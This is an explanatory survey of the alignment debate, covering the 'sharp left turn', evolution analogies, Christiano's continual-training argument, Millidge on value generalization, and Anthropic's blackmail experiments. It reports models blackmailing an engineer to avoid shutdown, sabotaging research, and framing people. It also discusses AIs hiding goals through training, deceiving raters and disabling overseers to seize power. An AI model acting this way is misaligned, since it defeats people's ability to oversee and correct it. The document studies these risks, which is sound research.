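Soares, who also worked at MIRI, gave the predicted transition its name in 2022. He expects that a team will eventually build an AI whose skills extend so far beyond its training that it can master physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thinks the AI will probably not need specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. He predicts that its alignment will fail at the same time.

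He describes an imaginary company called OpenMind that trains its AI in video games and simulations. The AI follows objectives given in plain English. It lets certain characters remove it from a game, which is meant to teach it to accept being shut down, and it learns not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. It answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions. The company concludes that alignment was easy after all.

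Then the AI's abilities grow rapidly. OpenMind had also trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this training still holds because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal. Its training to accept shutdown no longer holds. An AI that has been shut down can't achieve much, so nearly any goal gives a capable planner some reason to avoid it. Soares compares general ability to a well that many kinds of training lead a system into. The well has a "free parameter", the goal that the ability serves, and he sees no comparable well for the goal that designers want.

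Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean an AI gaining the kind of general intelligence that separates humans from chimpanzees. He does not mean an AI that repeatedly redesigns itself, and humans reached this intelligence without being able to redesign their own brains. *Sharp Left Turn*, a review of his essay, suggests how ordinary training could produce the change. A network might begin as a loose collection of habits that together roughly serve some goal. Training strongly favours a more coherent agent, which earns more reward. But that agent could earn more reward while pursuing a somewhat different goal, and nothing in the process specifically preserves the old one.

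This danger is separate from that of unreached states, because the goal could change while the agent is still in familiar situations. Training would work against a new goal that did badly there, so the new goal would have to perform about as well as the old one or come with enough extra skill to make up the difference. The review includes no experiment, and its writer admits to not understanding the problem well.

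The case also rests on the claim that current alignment methods are shallow. Developers do not have a deep theory of why these methods work, and they cannot refine the methods on highly capable systems before such systems exist. If the methods are shallow, they might shape behaviour well enough in today's systems but have little effect on a system that thinks in very different ways.

The prediction is hard to test in advance. Soares doesn't count a language model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence against it, because he expects systems to do well on such measures until the sharp left turn happens. He admits that sceptics are therefore likely to stay sceptical until it is too late, which he calls an inconvenient property of his model. He writes that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain ability thresholds without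 a sharp left turn, though he cannot say beforehand which ones.

### What human evolution shows

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors with high inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives. Those ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it. People today can understand genetic fitness, but few have made it their goal. They invented condoms, which let them enjoy sex without reproducing, and they would fight any attempt to take away their enjoyment of good food.

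The timing matters to Yudkowsky's argument. By his account, farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human ability, and even then people's behaviour did not immediately diverge from genetic fitness. It diverged later, when contraception and many other technologies arrived within a short period.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case for a wider audience in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, one of the book's online resources, explains why evolution produced substitutes for fitness. A squirrel that stored nuts to have descendants would have to understand winter, hunger and mating. Its ancestors needed to survive the winter long before they could have understood these things, so natural selection favoured squirrels that had an urge to hide nuts. Similarly, our ancestors had to eat before they could understand nutrition,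 and they evolved a taste for sugar instead. In both cases the learner could not yet represent the intended goal, so selection could not favour that goal.

Language models are in a better position, since they learn about health, honesty and human wishes from text before reinforcement learning begins. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is not enough, because the training data still do not clearly separate helping people from getting people to say they were helped. They cite models that flatter their users, sometimes to the point of contributing to psychosis. This shows that feedback can reward the wrong goal even in everyday situations. Developers can at least observe the flattery and try to correct it, which they could not do if it appeared only in states the model had never reached.

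How badly evolution failed is also debatable. In *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, Katja Grace argues that humanity is plausibly doing "astonishingly well" by natural selection's standards, though not as well as creatures who cared only about their species' survival would. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* makes the opposite case by asking whether you would agree to die now so that something devoted entirely to spreading your genes could take your place, which hardly anyone would. The two positions are compatible because human behaviour still spreads human genes, even though people do not want this for its own sake. New technology could widen the gap between what people want and what spreads their genes.

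Quintin Pope makes the strongest challenge to the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that human ability rose suddenly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost all of that learning disappears when they die, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once human culture could preserve even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, knowledge would have grown about 100,000 times faster than through genes.

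AI developers do not train millions of systems and then throw away nearly everything those systems learned, so they have no such waste to eliminate. Pope thinks AI could still improve very quickly, for example by contributing to AI research, but he sees no reason to expect a leap like the one humans made.

He also objects to the comparison between ancient and modern goals. People alive today learned what to value in the modern world from the start, rather than learning it on the savannah and then moving to a city. Human history therefore shows that the same kind of brain behaves differently when it has different experiences, but not what happens when an agent that has finished learning enters a new situation.

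Both objections are convincing but limited. They remove most of evolution's support for a sudden leap and weaken its support for a failure of goals, but they do not affect the smiles argument, which does not rely on evolution. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* offers a closer comparison to training, since breeders, unlike nature, choose the traits they want. But breeders can select only for what they see, so one who never lets dogs near sheep will learn little about how the dogs would treat a flock.

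### Ideas that keep producing new options

Pope's explanation depends on people passing on what they have learned, but a society could also pass on a great deal of nonsense. For knowledge to grow, people must generate new ideas, select the good ones, and accumulate them, so that each becomes a starting point for others. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense.

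An AI that can run this loop by itself can keep improving without new data from people. In chess or formal mathematics, selection is comparatively easy because a program can check whether a game is won or a proof is valid. In law, business or military strategy, the AI would need good judgement of its own and what it could learn from experiments. Developers who want an AI to run a company would want it to have that judgement, since a chief executive has to keep working out new things in unfamiliar areas.

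An agent that invents a technology can create new options for itself and changes the situations it will face, which gives it further ideas. Because of this loop, agent-induced distribution shift has no natural end. Better methods of reasoning apply just as well after each change because the agent keeps getting feedback on which plans work, but it gets no comparable feedback on whether its aims are still the right ones.

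A thought experiment applies this to a designer who is more like an AI developer than evolution is. In it, a demigod called Ev creates human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them brains that learn throughout life, along with innate drives that supply the reward. Sweet food is pleasant, injury hurts, and it feels good to look out over the land from a height, which helps them spot food and danger. She tests them in the Africa of the time, adjusts the drives until they do well, and leaves.

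When Ev returns in 2025, people are drinking cola, and some take a drug to suppress the hunger she gave them. Others use contraception or spend the day indoors exploring video game landscapes. Ev designed the drives carefully and tested them, but she would have struggled to foresee any of this because people invented these options after she left. In this analogy, Ev represents the programmers, a human lifetime represents an AI's training, and her long absence represents a period in which AI systems reach conclusions and act on them without detailed human approval.

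Pope's objection about waste does not apply to the story, since Ev is an intelligent designer and the surprise does not depend on a single sudden leap. His point about fresh learning still applies, because each modern person grows up with the new options and learns from them. But unlike the reward in CoinRun, Ev's reward was wrong, because it favoured sweetness when she wanted health. If people kept learning under the rewards she gave them, they would just come to like cola more. Further training would help if Ev also changed the rewards.

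Ev was also absent for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers can watch their systems, inspect their internals, and retrain them. How much this helps depends on whether people can follow what the AI is doing. Developers who make each discovery together with the AI can say what they want done with it, but they are closer to Ev's position if the AI makes a thousand discoveries before anyone looks.

Even a watchful designer may not know which correction to make. Suppose people one day replace their DNA with a different molecule that never causes cancer. Ev might be delighted, because people are still passing on their genes in some form, or appalled, because she cared about DNA. She may never have thought about the difference. Training can't teach an agent to choose between two versions of a goal if its designer hasn't chosen between them.

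### What remains if progress is slow and AI is honest

Parts of this case depend on deception. A treacherous turn requires an AI that can predict how its supervisors will react and that acts to avoid correction. In point 13 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky roughly guesses that if deception is about average in how early it appears, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligent AI will first appear after AI has become capable of deception. Good test results would be much less reassuring by then.

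Other parts of the case depend on how fast ability grows. Yudkowsky argues in point 15 that a rapid gain in ability could break many safeguards at about the same time, before anyone had learned from the first failure. Slower progress would give developers more time to deal with each new group of options. In the example of a state behind 20 steps, an agent that spent a long time at *p* = 0.7 would visit the state often enough to receive some correction before it reached *p* = 0.9. Paul Christiano replies that training can keep pace with ability in this way.

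But an honest AI that improved slowly would still gain options it had never had. Its goals would still get less correction than its beliefs, and it might invent possibilities that nobody had thought to test. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another of the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes the remaining difficulty without assuming anything about speed. However gradual the improvement, there will be a first time that an AI is able to kill its developers or resist correction. They must align it before then, and the alignment must still hold afterward.

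A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that the two situations differ but thinks they may be similar in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. This is a fair reply to the general argument, because almost every useful product has to work in places where its makers did not test it. Anyone arguing for worry therefore has to identify a difference that would affect the AI's choices.

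The best candidate is a state in which an attempt to seize power would succeed. Even an AI with a harmful goal has a reason not to try while it would fail, but it loses that reason once it could succeed. Developers can simulate such opportunities and train the AI to refuse them. In point 14, Yudkowsky predicts that this would produce only local patches, which would almost certainly break in a superintelligent system. He offers no experimental evidence, but researchers can measure how well such training generalizes in weaker systems.

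## The case that training keeps pace with ability

Yudkowsky's prediction about local patches assumes that an AI trained at one level of ability will then act at a far higher one. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training language models on human ratings, doubts that developers will have to make such a leap. His reply to *AGI Ruin*, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), lists 27 disagreements. In the ninth, he writes that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a drastic transfer from low intelligence to high, as opposed to "continuously training as intelligence gradually increases". An AI would then gain new options a few at a time and get feedback on how it used them.

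Christiano accepts much of the pessimists' case. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will deliberately disempower humanity. He expects the world to become unrecognizable within years, possibly months, of AI's first large effects, so his gradual steps could follow one another quickly. He also thinks developers probably cannot build any reward function that an arbitrarily smart AI could safely pursue as hard as possible. He is most hopeful about one that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent". *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), which draws on Christiano's arguments, also takes a middle position, accepting that an AI takeover is plausible but rejecting Yudkowsky's case for putting the chance above 98%.

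In his eighteenth disagreement, Christiano also prefers to compare training to animal breeding rather than natural selection. If somebody had bred people to be friendly and accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely show both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people had continuously run the breeding, he thinks the breeding would plausibly break down only far beyond current human abilities. Here the breeders become more able along with the people they breed, as he hopes AI supervisors will.

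A member of MIRI's staff, speaking personally, gave tigers as an example of what selection can leave unchecked. Deer are bad at telling orange from green, so tigers evolved a colour that hides them from deer but that people find glaring. Another commenter replied that neural networks tend towards simple solutions, so their unchecked features do not vary at random, and that developers can specify billions of examples of what they want. This commenter saw the real question as whether the simplest solution that fits the examples is the intended one.

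### What continual training could guarantee

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) had already described a setting in which continual training would be enough. An AI makes a long series of decisions, and a few bad ones would do little harm. Developers can train it on the decisions that come up in practice, without having to guess the difficult ones in advance. When its situation changes, the AI may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the damage adds up to much.

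Suppose the AI makes T decisions. Let U<sub>t</sub>(y) be the value people can expect if the AI does *y* at decision *t* and behaves as intended from then on. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change this value, and let *k* be the delay, counted in decisions, before training can take account of what the AI did. Christiano's aim is for the AI's total shortfall, compared with an AI that always behaves as intended, to stay within

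C × ρ × k × √T

where C is a constant. If the AI does y<sub>t</sub> when the intended action was y\*<sub>t</sub>, that decision loses U<sub>t</sub>(y\*<sub>t</sub>) − U<sub>t</sub>(y<sub>t</sub>). Because U<sub>t</sub> assumes good behaviour afterwards, U<sub>t</sub>(y<sub>t</sub>) is equal to U<sub>t+1</sub>(y\*<sub>t+1</sub>). When one adds up all the losses, the middle terms cancel, leaving the value of behaving well throughout minus the value of what the AI actually did. So a learning method that keeps the separate losses small also keeps the total small.

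If C is 1 and *k* is 10, the limit after 10,000 decisions is 1,000ρ, or a tenth of ρ per decision. After a million decisions it is 10,000ρ, or a hundredth of ρ per decision. But if a single decision could destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as everything at stake, so a limit of 1,000ρ doesn't rule out losing all of it.

Mathematicians can prove limits of this form for convex problems, where the errors form a single bowl and every downhill path leads to the bottom. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but Christiano argues that something similar should still hold, provided that training can find the intended behaviour about as easily as unintended behaviour. He reports that the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this.

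Some differences between goals appear only as an agent becomes more capable. The case that continual training can handle them depends on five conditions. The agent's ability must rise in small steps, and training must continue in the new states the agent reaches. Feedback in those states must favour the intended goal. People must be able to survive the agent's first errors, and training must still be able to change the network's goal.

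### Small steps in ability

If ability jumps, an agent can enter many kinds of distinguishing state before anyone has corrected its behavior in any of them. In the example of the state behind 20 steps, *p* would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 between one round of training and the next.

Christiano expects smaller steps partly because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which selects against any system that hides its ability. He argues that before an AI can design molecular machines, another will have done something slightly less impressive. He also expects AI to get better at AI research gradually, with no special threshold at which it becomes able to improve itself. By the time it can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

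Ramana Kumar, who collected arguments on both sides, offers the argument that companies will push AI as hard as they can in every profitable field, including bioengineering, psychology and AI research itself. That should leave little unused ability to emerge suddenly, so developers can try their methods on a slightly weaker system before depending on them in a stronger one. They would also have time to improve methods that turned out to be shallow, as Soares says the present ones are. However, this argument covers only abilities that companies want and measure, so it gives less reason to expect smooth progress in others, such as recognizing when nobody is watching.

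The computer scientist Boaz Barak defended a similar view in the discussion of his essay *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He noted in 2025 that the length of the tasks AI could complete was growing roughly fourfold a year. On that trend, he expects appreciable gaps between an AI that matches one top hacker, one that matches a top team and one that matches a leading state. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, alignment fails after a single 16-hour run on 200,000 processors. Barak doesn't believe a technique could work one day and fail completely after such a run. When a critic pointed out that models often look good under light optimization and go wrong under more, Barak agreed that things can get worse with scale but said he expects developers to see it happening.

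Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, is less reassured. In a comment on Christiano's 2022 essay, he predicted that the dangerous systems would be agents that plan with a model of the world and learn by reinforcement, not language models trained mainly to predict text. He thought that once the field focused mainly on such agents, it might take only a couple of years, or no time at all, to be able to build one that could destroy the world. Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning to language models, so his distinction is now less clear. Another commenter noted that a couple of years would fit Christiano's own expectations, so Byrnes and Christiano may disagree less about timing than about how much correction developers can do in that time.

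Byrnes has since made a different argument that doesn't depend on the type of AI. An AI that can generate, select and accumulate ideas by itself could become far more capable without a new training run. Small steps between models would then give little protection, because much of the growth in ability would happen after each model's release.

Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general ability will not make large jumps while inputs such as computing power and research effort rise fairly gradually. The company concludes that its methods do not have to work for arbitrarily capable systems. But research effort might rise steeply once AI does much of the research, and the assumption does not cover that case.

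### Training in the new states

An agent can also reach new states after training ends, for example by gaining tools, permissions or a store of notes about what has worked. It will enter those states with whatever goal it had at the end of training.

In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed that agents keep learning from experience. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), by Byrnes, quotes their plan for keeping such agents aligned. Users would report how satisfied they were, and developers would adjust the reward function in response as the agent learned, to "identify and correct any misalignment". The agent would learn mostly from measurements of its surroundings, and a small amount of human feedback would determine how to select and combine them.

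This resembles Christiano's hope for a reward function that improves along with the agent. Byrnes argues that it won't work, starting from the known problems of specification gaming, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend, and goal misgeneralization. User reports do not clearly solve either problem, since an agent might satisfy people by misleading them, and a reward function that suits familiar situations may be wrong in new ones.

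The speed of updates also matters, because in Christiano's formula the possible damage grows with the delay *k*. If a million copies of an AI are at work, they will make a huge number of decisions between an error and its correction, even with daily updates.

Developers can collect little or no feedback in advance about some states. Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), gives the example of how an AI would behave after somebody had cured cancer or invented nanotechnology. Developers might also want to train an AI on tasks that take many months or need very expensive equipment, but they could make only a few attempts.

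### Feedback that supervisors can get right

If supervisors mistakenly reward the rival goal's choice in a new state, further training strengthens the wrong goal. This can cause great harm even when each mistake is small. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days. AI could still ruin that world through thousands of small changes that nobody understood.

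John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks this problem defeats any plan that relies on feedback alone. Human approval is an easy signal to use, but he expects it to fail badly once an AI is powerful enough. Optimists answer that developers will notice the failures and fix them. Wentworth replies that whatever developers look at to decide something is wrong is the feedback that really steers the project, and that people often fail to recognize problems even in hindsight.

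Alexander Turner replied that an AI need not pursue reward. Reward changes the network, and its effect depends on which ways of thinking those changes strengthen. Suppose an AI says that it hates dogs and then denies having said so. A penalty for the lie weakens whatever produced it. The AI might learn "if a human would lie, be honest", or something much stranger, but it doesn't have to learn to seek approval. Turner noted that people also learn from reward and do not generally try to maximize it.

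Wentworth answered that he meant whatever the designers ultimately consult to judge how the AI is doing, not the reward signal. After they talked in person, Turner agreed that designers cannot align an AI just by watching whether it behaves well and adjusting the next one, unless they have some theory for interpreting what they see. He still thought this was different from Wentworth's original claim. If both are right, imperfect feedback can produce a good goal, but developers may be unable to tell whether it has.

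A more hopeful commenter argued that people are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases and would reliably say that they don't want to be killed. Their answers help only if people understand what an AI's plan would do, and other AI systems might explain it to them. Google DeepMind intends to use AI for oversight in this way once systems become powerful enough.

Christiano defended a plan of this kind in December 2022, in a discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. One AI, the planner, proposes plans and earns reward based on how people rate them. Another, the supervisor, helps people work out what the plans would do. Alfour asked what would happen if the supervisor could judge plans only up to a day ahead. In his scenario, the planner would learn to avoid plans that went wrong within a day or so. It might then gain the ability to plan years ahead and propose something that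 would turn out badly much later. The supervisor and the people would approve it.

Christiano asked how the planner would gain this ability without the supervisor gaining it too. Alfour suggested that the planner might search the internet for learning techniques, try nine that failed and then find one that worked. But in Christiano's version of the plan, the planner and supervisor share a network and see the same results, so the supervisor could also benefit from the tenth technique.

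However, sharing a network does not guarantee honest answers. Christiano's own research concerns cases where a planner implicitly understands something that the supervisor does not use in its answers. At the end of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he lists several related problems, such as bad actions that have no consequences people can recognize for many years.

Alfour also worried that more and more of the planner's thinking would happen outside the network, in its notes and tools, where nobody had trained it to be safe. Christiano compared this to people before the invention of writing worrying about how writing would change human values. He argued that their descendants would have a long time to deal with that problem, and that an aligned AI would be better placed than we are to deal with the similar problem it faces. Alfour replied that AI will change much faster than human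 culture did. Christiano thought the AI should also get faster at handling the changes, and they left the question open.

Byrnes doubts that supervisors can keep up once an AI can judge for itself which of its ideas are sound. He also does not think that such an AI can solve this problem by doing the alignment research. A tool that makes researchers 50% more productive would be welcome, but an AI that could replace them would already have the independence that makes supervision difficult, so they would have to align it before it could take over the research.

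Carlsmith hopes to get around this by having each generation of AI help to supervise a slightly more capable one. Developers could run many copies of a trusted older model, give them plenty of time and divide the work into smaller parts. He is unsure how far this can go if the new model is much more capable than the old one, and asks whether a giant team of average online gig workers could evaluate research in string theory. But he thinks some mistakes in feedback may do limited damage. An AI that learned to cheat because its supervisors didn't notice will not necessarily try to seize power as soon as it can.

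### From cooperation to betrayal

A model in continual training can learn from an error only if people can still act on that error afterwards. If the trees in Tree Gridworld never grew back, a correction made after the last one fell would be too late.

A commenter on Christiano's essay accepted that developers can train an AI continuously as its intelligence increases, but said this doesn't resolve the worry, because the gap that matters is between cooperation and betrayal. The commenter argued that an AI would generally betray people only when it was confident of winning, so developers would have no earlier betrayals to train it on.

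This could happen even if ability grew smoothly. Suppose an AI's chance of successfully seizing power starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each round of training. If it will act only once that chance reaches 95%, it will cooperate for 94 rounds.

Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks researchers can learn from earlier tries and study in advance how an AI might change its behaviour to look aligned. In his discussion with Alfour, he described how a laboratory experiment could demonstrate this convincingly. An AI could cheat to get more reward, but an overseer would correct it. A smart enough AI could disable the overseer. If AIs behaved well at every lower level of ability and then disabled the overseer as soon as they could, researchers would have seen a small version of the betrayal.

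He expected such evidence to persuade leading AI companies to slow down, though he saw several ways it could fall short. The companies might find the problem hard to fix and delay only briefly. Training with human overseers might prevent takeovers by AIs up to human level but fail with more capable ones. An AI hiding a long-term goal might also give no such warning. However, Christiano thought it more likely than not that researchers could study this kind of deception in advance, if it turns out to be a problem at all.

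Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of your town to see how he would behave as dictator of your country. It is a poor test because the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job. Barak replies that there will be many Bobs, each with more real responsibility than the last. One does an intern's work, a later one manages a team, and another may run an actual town. For betrayal to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. An early model would also have to identify with later ones and wait for them to act. Barak finds it much more likely that people will see increasingly large failures, though he admits they might explain these away.

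One critic answered that developers could fix every failure they observed and still miss the one that mattered, since the final test of their monitoring comes only with an AI that can take over. Barak also objects to the book's comparison of AI progress to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a reward and the top one explodes. He argues that experience with AI so far does not suggest that the world is like this. That experience comes only from the lower rungs, so it cannot rule out an explosion at the top, but it does show that people can learn something on the way up.

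Carlsmith calls the underlying difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI must reject catastrophic options, but nobody can safely test this by offering it real ones. He suggests that developers increase an AI's ability while it has no dangerous options, study it thoroughly, and only then give it more power, rather than doing both at once. He compares this to giving a friend the chance to rob you, which is riskier if you first give the friend an intelligence-enhancing drug.

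Under this approach, each generation of AI only has to reject the dangerous options it actually has, including any chance to escape and improve itself without permission, and help developers align the next generation. No single generation has to stay aligned all the way to superintelligence.

Carlsmith illustrates the remaining leap with an example about American football fans. Suppose an AI could press a button to get more computing power, which would help with almost any task, and developers train it not to. They want to be sure it also won't press the button when it first talks to Miami Dolphins fans, so they check whether the training carries over to fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills. If it does, and the AI isn't trying to mislead them, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans. But Carlsmith acknowledges that a real opportunity to seize power may differ from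 every safe test in ways that matter more than which team a fan supports. Safe tests also become scarcer as AIs become more capable, since a very manipulative AI might be dangerous even to talk to.

The commenter who raised the problem of betrayal also distrusted neural networks in general, because people can find unusual inputs, called adversarial examples, that make them fail badly. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), Carlsmith points out that image classifiers have this weakness and can still be reliable enough for real use, even outside the conditions of their training. This is reassuring about inputs that an AI happens to meet, but less so about an AI that searches through many plans for the one it rates highest, because the search may find exactly the cases where its judgement fails.

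### A goal that training can still change

Even if an agent with the wrong goal reaches a distinguishing state, does no lasting harm and gets accurate feedback, its goal may not change. Christiano's low-stakes argument assumes that training can find the intended behaviour fairly easily, and a well-established goal might make this harder. Experiments can test how long early goals persist.

An AI that behaves well only to keep its goal also shows no bad behavior for training to correct. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that, above some level of ability, AIs with very different motives would all do well in training, because doing well preserves their influence.

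Supervisors can make this worse by retraining the AI each time they detect a hidden goal, until they no longer detect one. The AI may end up hiding its goal better. Carlsmith distinguishes training an AI against a detection method from using the method only to check the result. Repeated checking can also favour concealment, but he expects training against the method to do so faster and more often. Developers who keep training an AI as it improves therefore need some tests that they never train it to pass.

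## The case that values carry further than ability

Continual training would have less to correct if an AI could learn the right preferences about a situation before it was able to reach that situation. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that this should usually be possible. People can judge many outcomes that nobody knows how to bring about, and an AI trained on their judgements can learn to judge those outcomes too. Steven Byrnes, who is sceptical of the conclusion, illustrates the idea with a super-plague, which he is against making even though he doesn't know how to make one.

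This offers a way round the problem of unvisited states. The CoinRun agent could learn what to do about a coin in an odd place only by playing a level that had one. A language model can read about a state it could not reach, and people can rate what it writes. A model that would get past all 20 steps in the earlier example only once in a million attempts could still say what an agent ought to do after them, though it might act differently if it got there.

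### Why judging may be easier than doing

Millidge started from a passing remark by researchers who train language models with human feedback. They suspected that a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output, usually generalizes better than the policy that learns from it. If that holds in general, an AI should be able to judge reliably which outcomes are good even when they are well beyond what it can produce.

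One piece of evidence is how small reward models can be. Developers often make one by adding a single layer to a large model that they have already trained:

r(s) = w · h(s) + b

Here h(s) is the list of numbers the large model uses to represent a situation *s*, and training has to find only the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If the list has 4,096 entries, there are 4,097 numbers to learn, compared with billions in the large model. Such a small addition could hardly work unless the large model already represented much of what people care about. Millidge adds that language models can tell ethical from unethical acts, and that they are not obviously worse at it than humans.

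For many problems in computer science, checking an answer takes far less work than finding one. Mathematicians can usually check a proof much faster than anyone could find it. Millidge sees a similar difference between recognizing a good situation and working out how to create it. The comparison works best for outcomes that people can picture. Anyone can approve of a pill that cures headaches and does no harm, but learning whether a particular molecule is such a pill takes a clinical trial. Judging a plan by its consequences requires some of the same ability as making it.

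Millidge finds the same order in human development. Young children know what they want, and notice when they aren't getting it, long before they can do much about it. Adults more often get into trouble because they don't know what they want or can't achieve it, and rarely because they mistake a bad situation for a good one. But these are judgments about one's own wishes, and an AI has to judge by somebody else's. The boy who chose a toy lorry for his grandmother knew what he wanted but misjudged what she would want.

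An AI can also be cautious about values. Millidge suggests that if it is unsure whether an outcome is good, it can assume the outcome is bad and will generally do fine. Suppose an unfamiliar plan gains 50 points if people like the result and loses 1,000 if they don't. It is worth trying only if the chance of a bad result is below 50 in 1,050, or about 5%, and an AI that always turns such plans down gives up at most 50 points each time. This approach is much less useful to an AI designing a bridge, which has to choose a thickness of steel and get it right.

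This kind of caution helps only if the AI is uncertain. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin without hesitating, and an AI that had confidently learned to maximize smiles would have no reason to treat heroin as a doubtful case.

### A pointer to what the model already knows

Much of what a language model knows about values comes from ordinary text, because people love to discuss them. Millidge therefore expects a model that gains a general understanding of the world to learn to understand human values with almost no extra effort. A commenter who disagreed with Byrnes listed some of the material: millions of personal stories with other people's reactions to them, court judgments, and thousands of philosophy books. Such text gives far more detailed guidance than humans got from liking sugar and disliking pain.

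Ramana Kumar's collection of arguments includes the suggestion that alignment needs only a "pointer" to knowledge the AI already has. An AI has to learn a great deal to become capable, and developers would then only have to direct it towards its knowledge of what people want. Kumar's example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which cost millions of dollars to train but only thousands to fine-tune to write summaries. If the model's understanding of people later improved, the same pointer would lead to the better understanding, so alignment could improve along with ability.

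However, a wrong pointer is just as easy to learn. A model that can predict what people want can probably also predict what they will approve of, what they would say they want, and how a helpful assistant in a story would behave. Following any of these would mostly lead to the same actions in everyday situations, so ordinary training may not determine which one the model follows. Greater knowledge would then make the model better at getting approval, including when people would approve of something bad for them.

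*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* accepts that a capable AI will probably understand what its supervisors want, but still expects alignment to fail. It argues that a bias towards simple solutions helps ability more than alignment. If so, evidence that models understand people does little by itself to show that alignment will generalise, since both sides expect models to have that understanding.

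Kumar also replies to Yudkowsky's claim that reality corrects beliefs but not goals. Developers train models on data about people's preferences, so a model loses reward for acting on the wrong preference, just as it does for making a wrong prediction. Developers already work hard on examples of safe behaviour. More capable models could help them write far more, until the examples were numerous and varied enough to constrain even a system more capable than its trainers.

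A commenter objected that the correction comes from the training signal, which only approximates what people want. An AI that deceives its raters gets better ratings. The objection is fair, and in a new situation there may be no ratings at all. People can rate situations in advance from a description, which is an advantage over CoinRun, but only if someone thinks to describe them. Kumar notes that supervisors can at least test an AI on hypothetical cases and look inside its network, and that the AI can't do either to them.

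### Knowing a value and keeping to it

Byrnes agrees with the optimists that if an AI is firmly motivated to be helpful or obedient, that motive can guide it in a wide range of situations, including many its training never covered. But he doubts whether the motive would stay firm in an AI that kept developing its own ideas, since these would repeatedly change its options and even the concepts it uses to describe the world. He compares this to the way a person's goals change over decades. Asking the person one question today, however searching, would reveal little about how their goals will change.

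Byrnes is particularly concerned that an AI might apply its inventiveness to its own motives. People invented video games, which gave them an easier way to enjoy a view. Similarly, an AI trained to help its users might find an easier way to satisfy whatever motives its training had actually instilled. Developers would like the AI to be creative about tasks such as protein design, but not about finding such shortcuts. Byrnes doesn't consider the problem hopeless, but he doesn't expect it to solve itself either, and he would want to know how the AI was built before saying more.

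People's present preferences are also not always worth carrying further. Byrnes gives the example of research on dangerous viruses, which he thinks creates a risk of laboratory leaks that far outweighs its benefits. Governments allow this research and often pay for it. An AI that faithfully followed their preferences would help with it, while one that talked them out of it would need better judgement than it could have learned from those preferences. He also mentions the possibility of giving AIs social and moral drives somewhat like our own and then accepting whatever they come to want, much as each generation does with the next. He doesn't think current training methods would produce such drives by default.

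Millidge's essay includes some reservations. It leaves open whose values an AI should have, and expresses uncertainty about how to instil any values in an agent that acts partly from habit and partly by planning. A reward model may also have weaknesses that a policy can exploit, especially if the policy is the more powerful network and trains directly against the reward model without constraints.

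The argument is therefore stronger about what an AI can know than about what it will do. Researchers can study how the two are connected by training a language model's judgements in one kind of situation and observing its actions in another.

### Training that teaches reasons

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that language models from several developers sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. Their main tests gave a model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

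They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the model's safety training, almost all of which had consisted of conversations without tools. When the model had tools and a goal of its own in a dramatic situation, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned from stories about AI. In line with this, it behaved worse in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas. The researchers generated tens of thousands of them, had a Claude model respond, and kept about 10,000 responses in which it did nothing wrong. Training on these responses helped surprisingly little. The researchers then told the model to think carefully about honesty, rules and human authority while it wrote its responses, and removed these instructions before training on the results. The new responses contained more reasoning about ethics, and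 training on them worked much better.

Finally, they tried conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. In one, the person responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity asks whether automatic defences should have more freedom to act without human approval. The model explains what to consider and says the decision belongs with the people who run the grid.

| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
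|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
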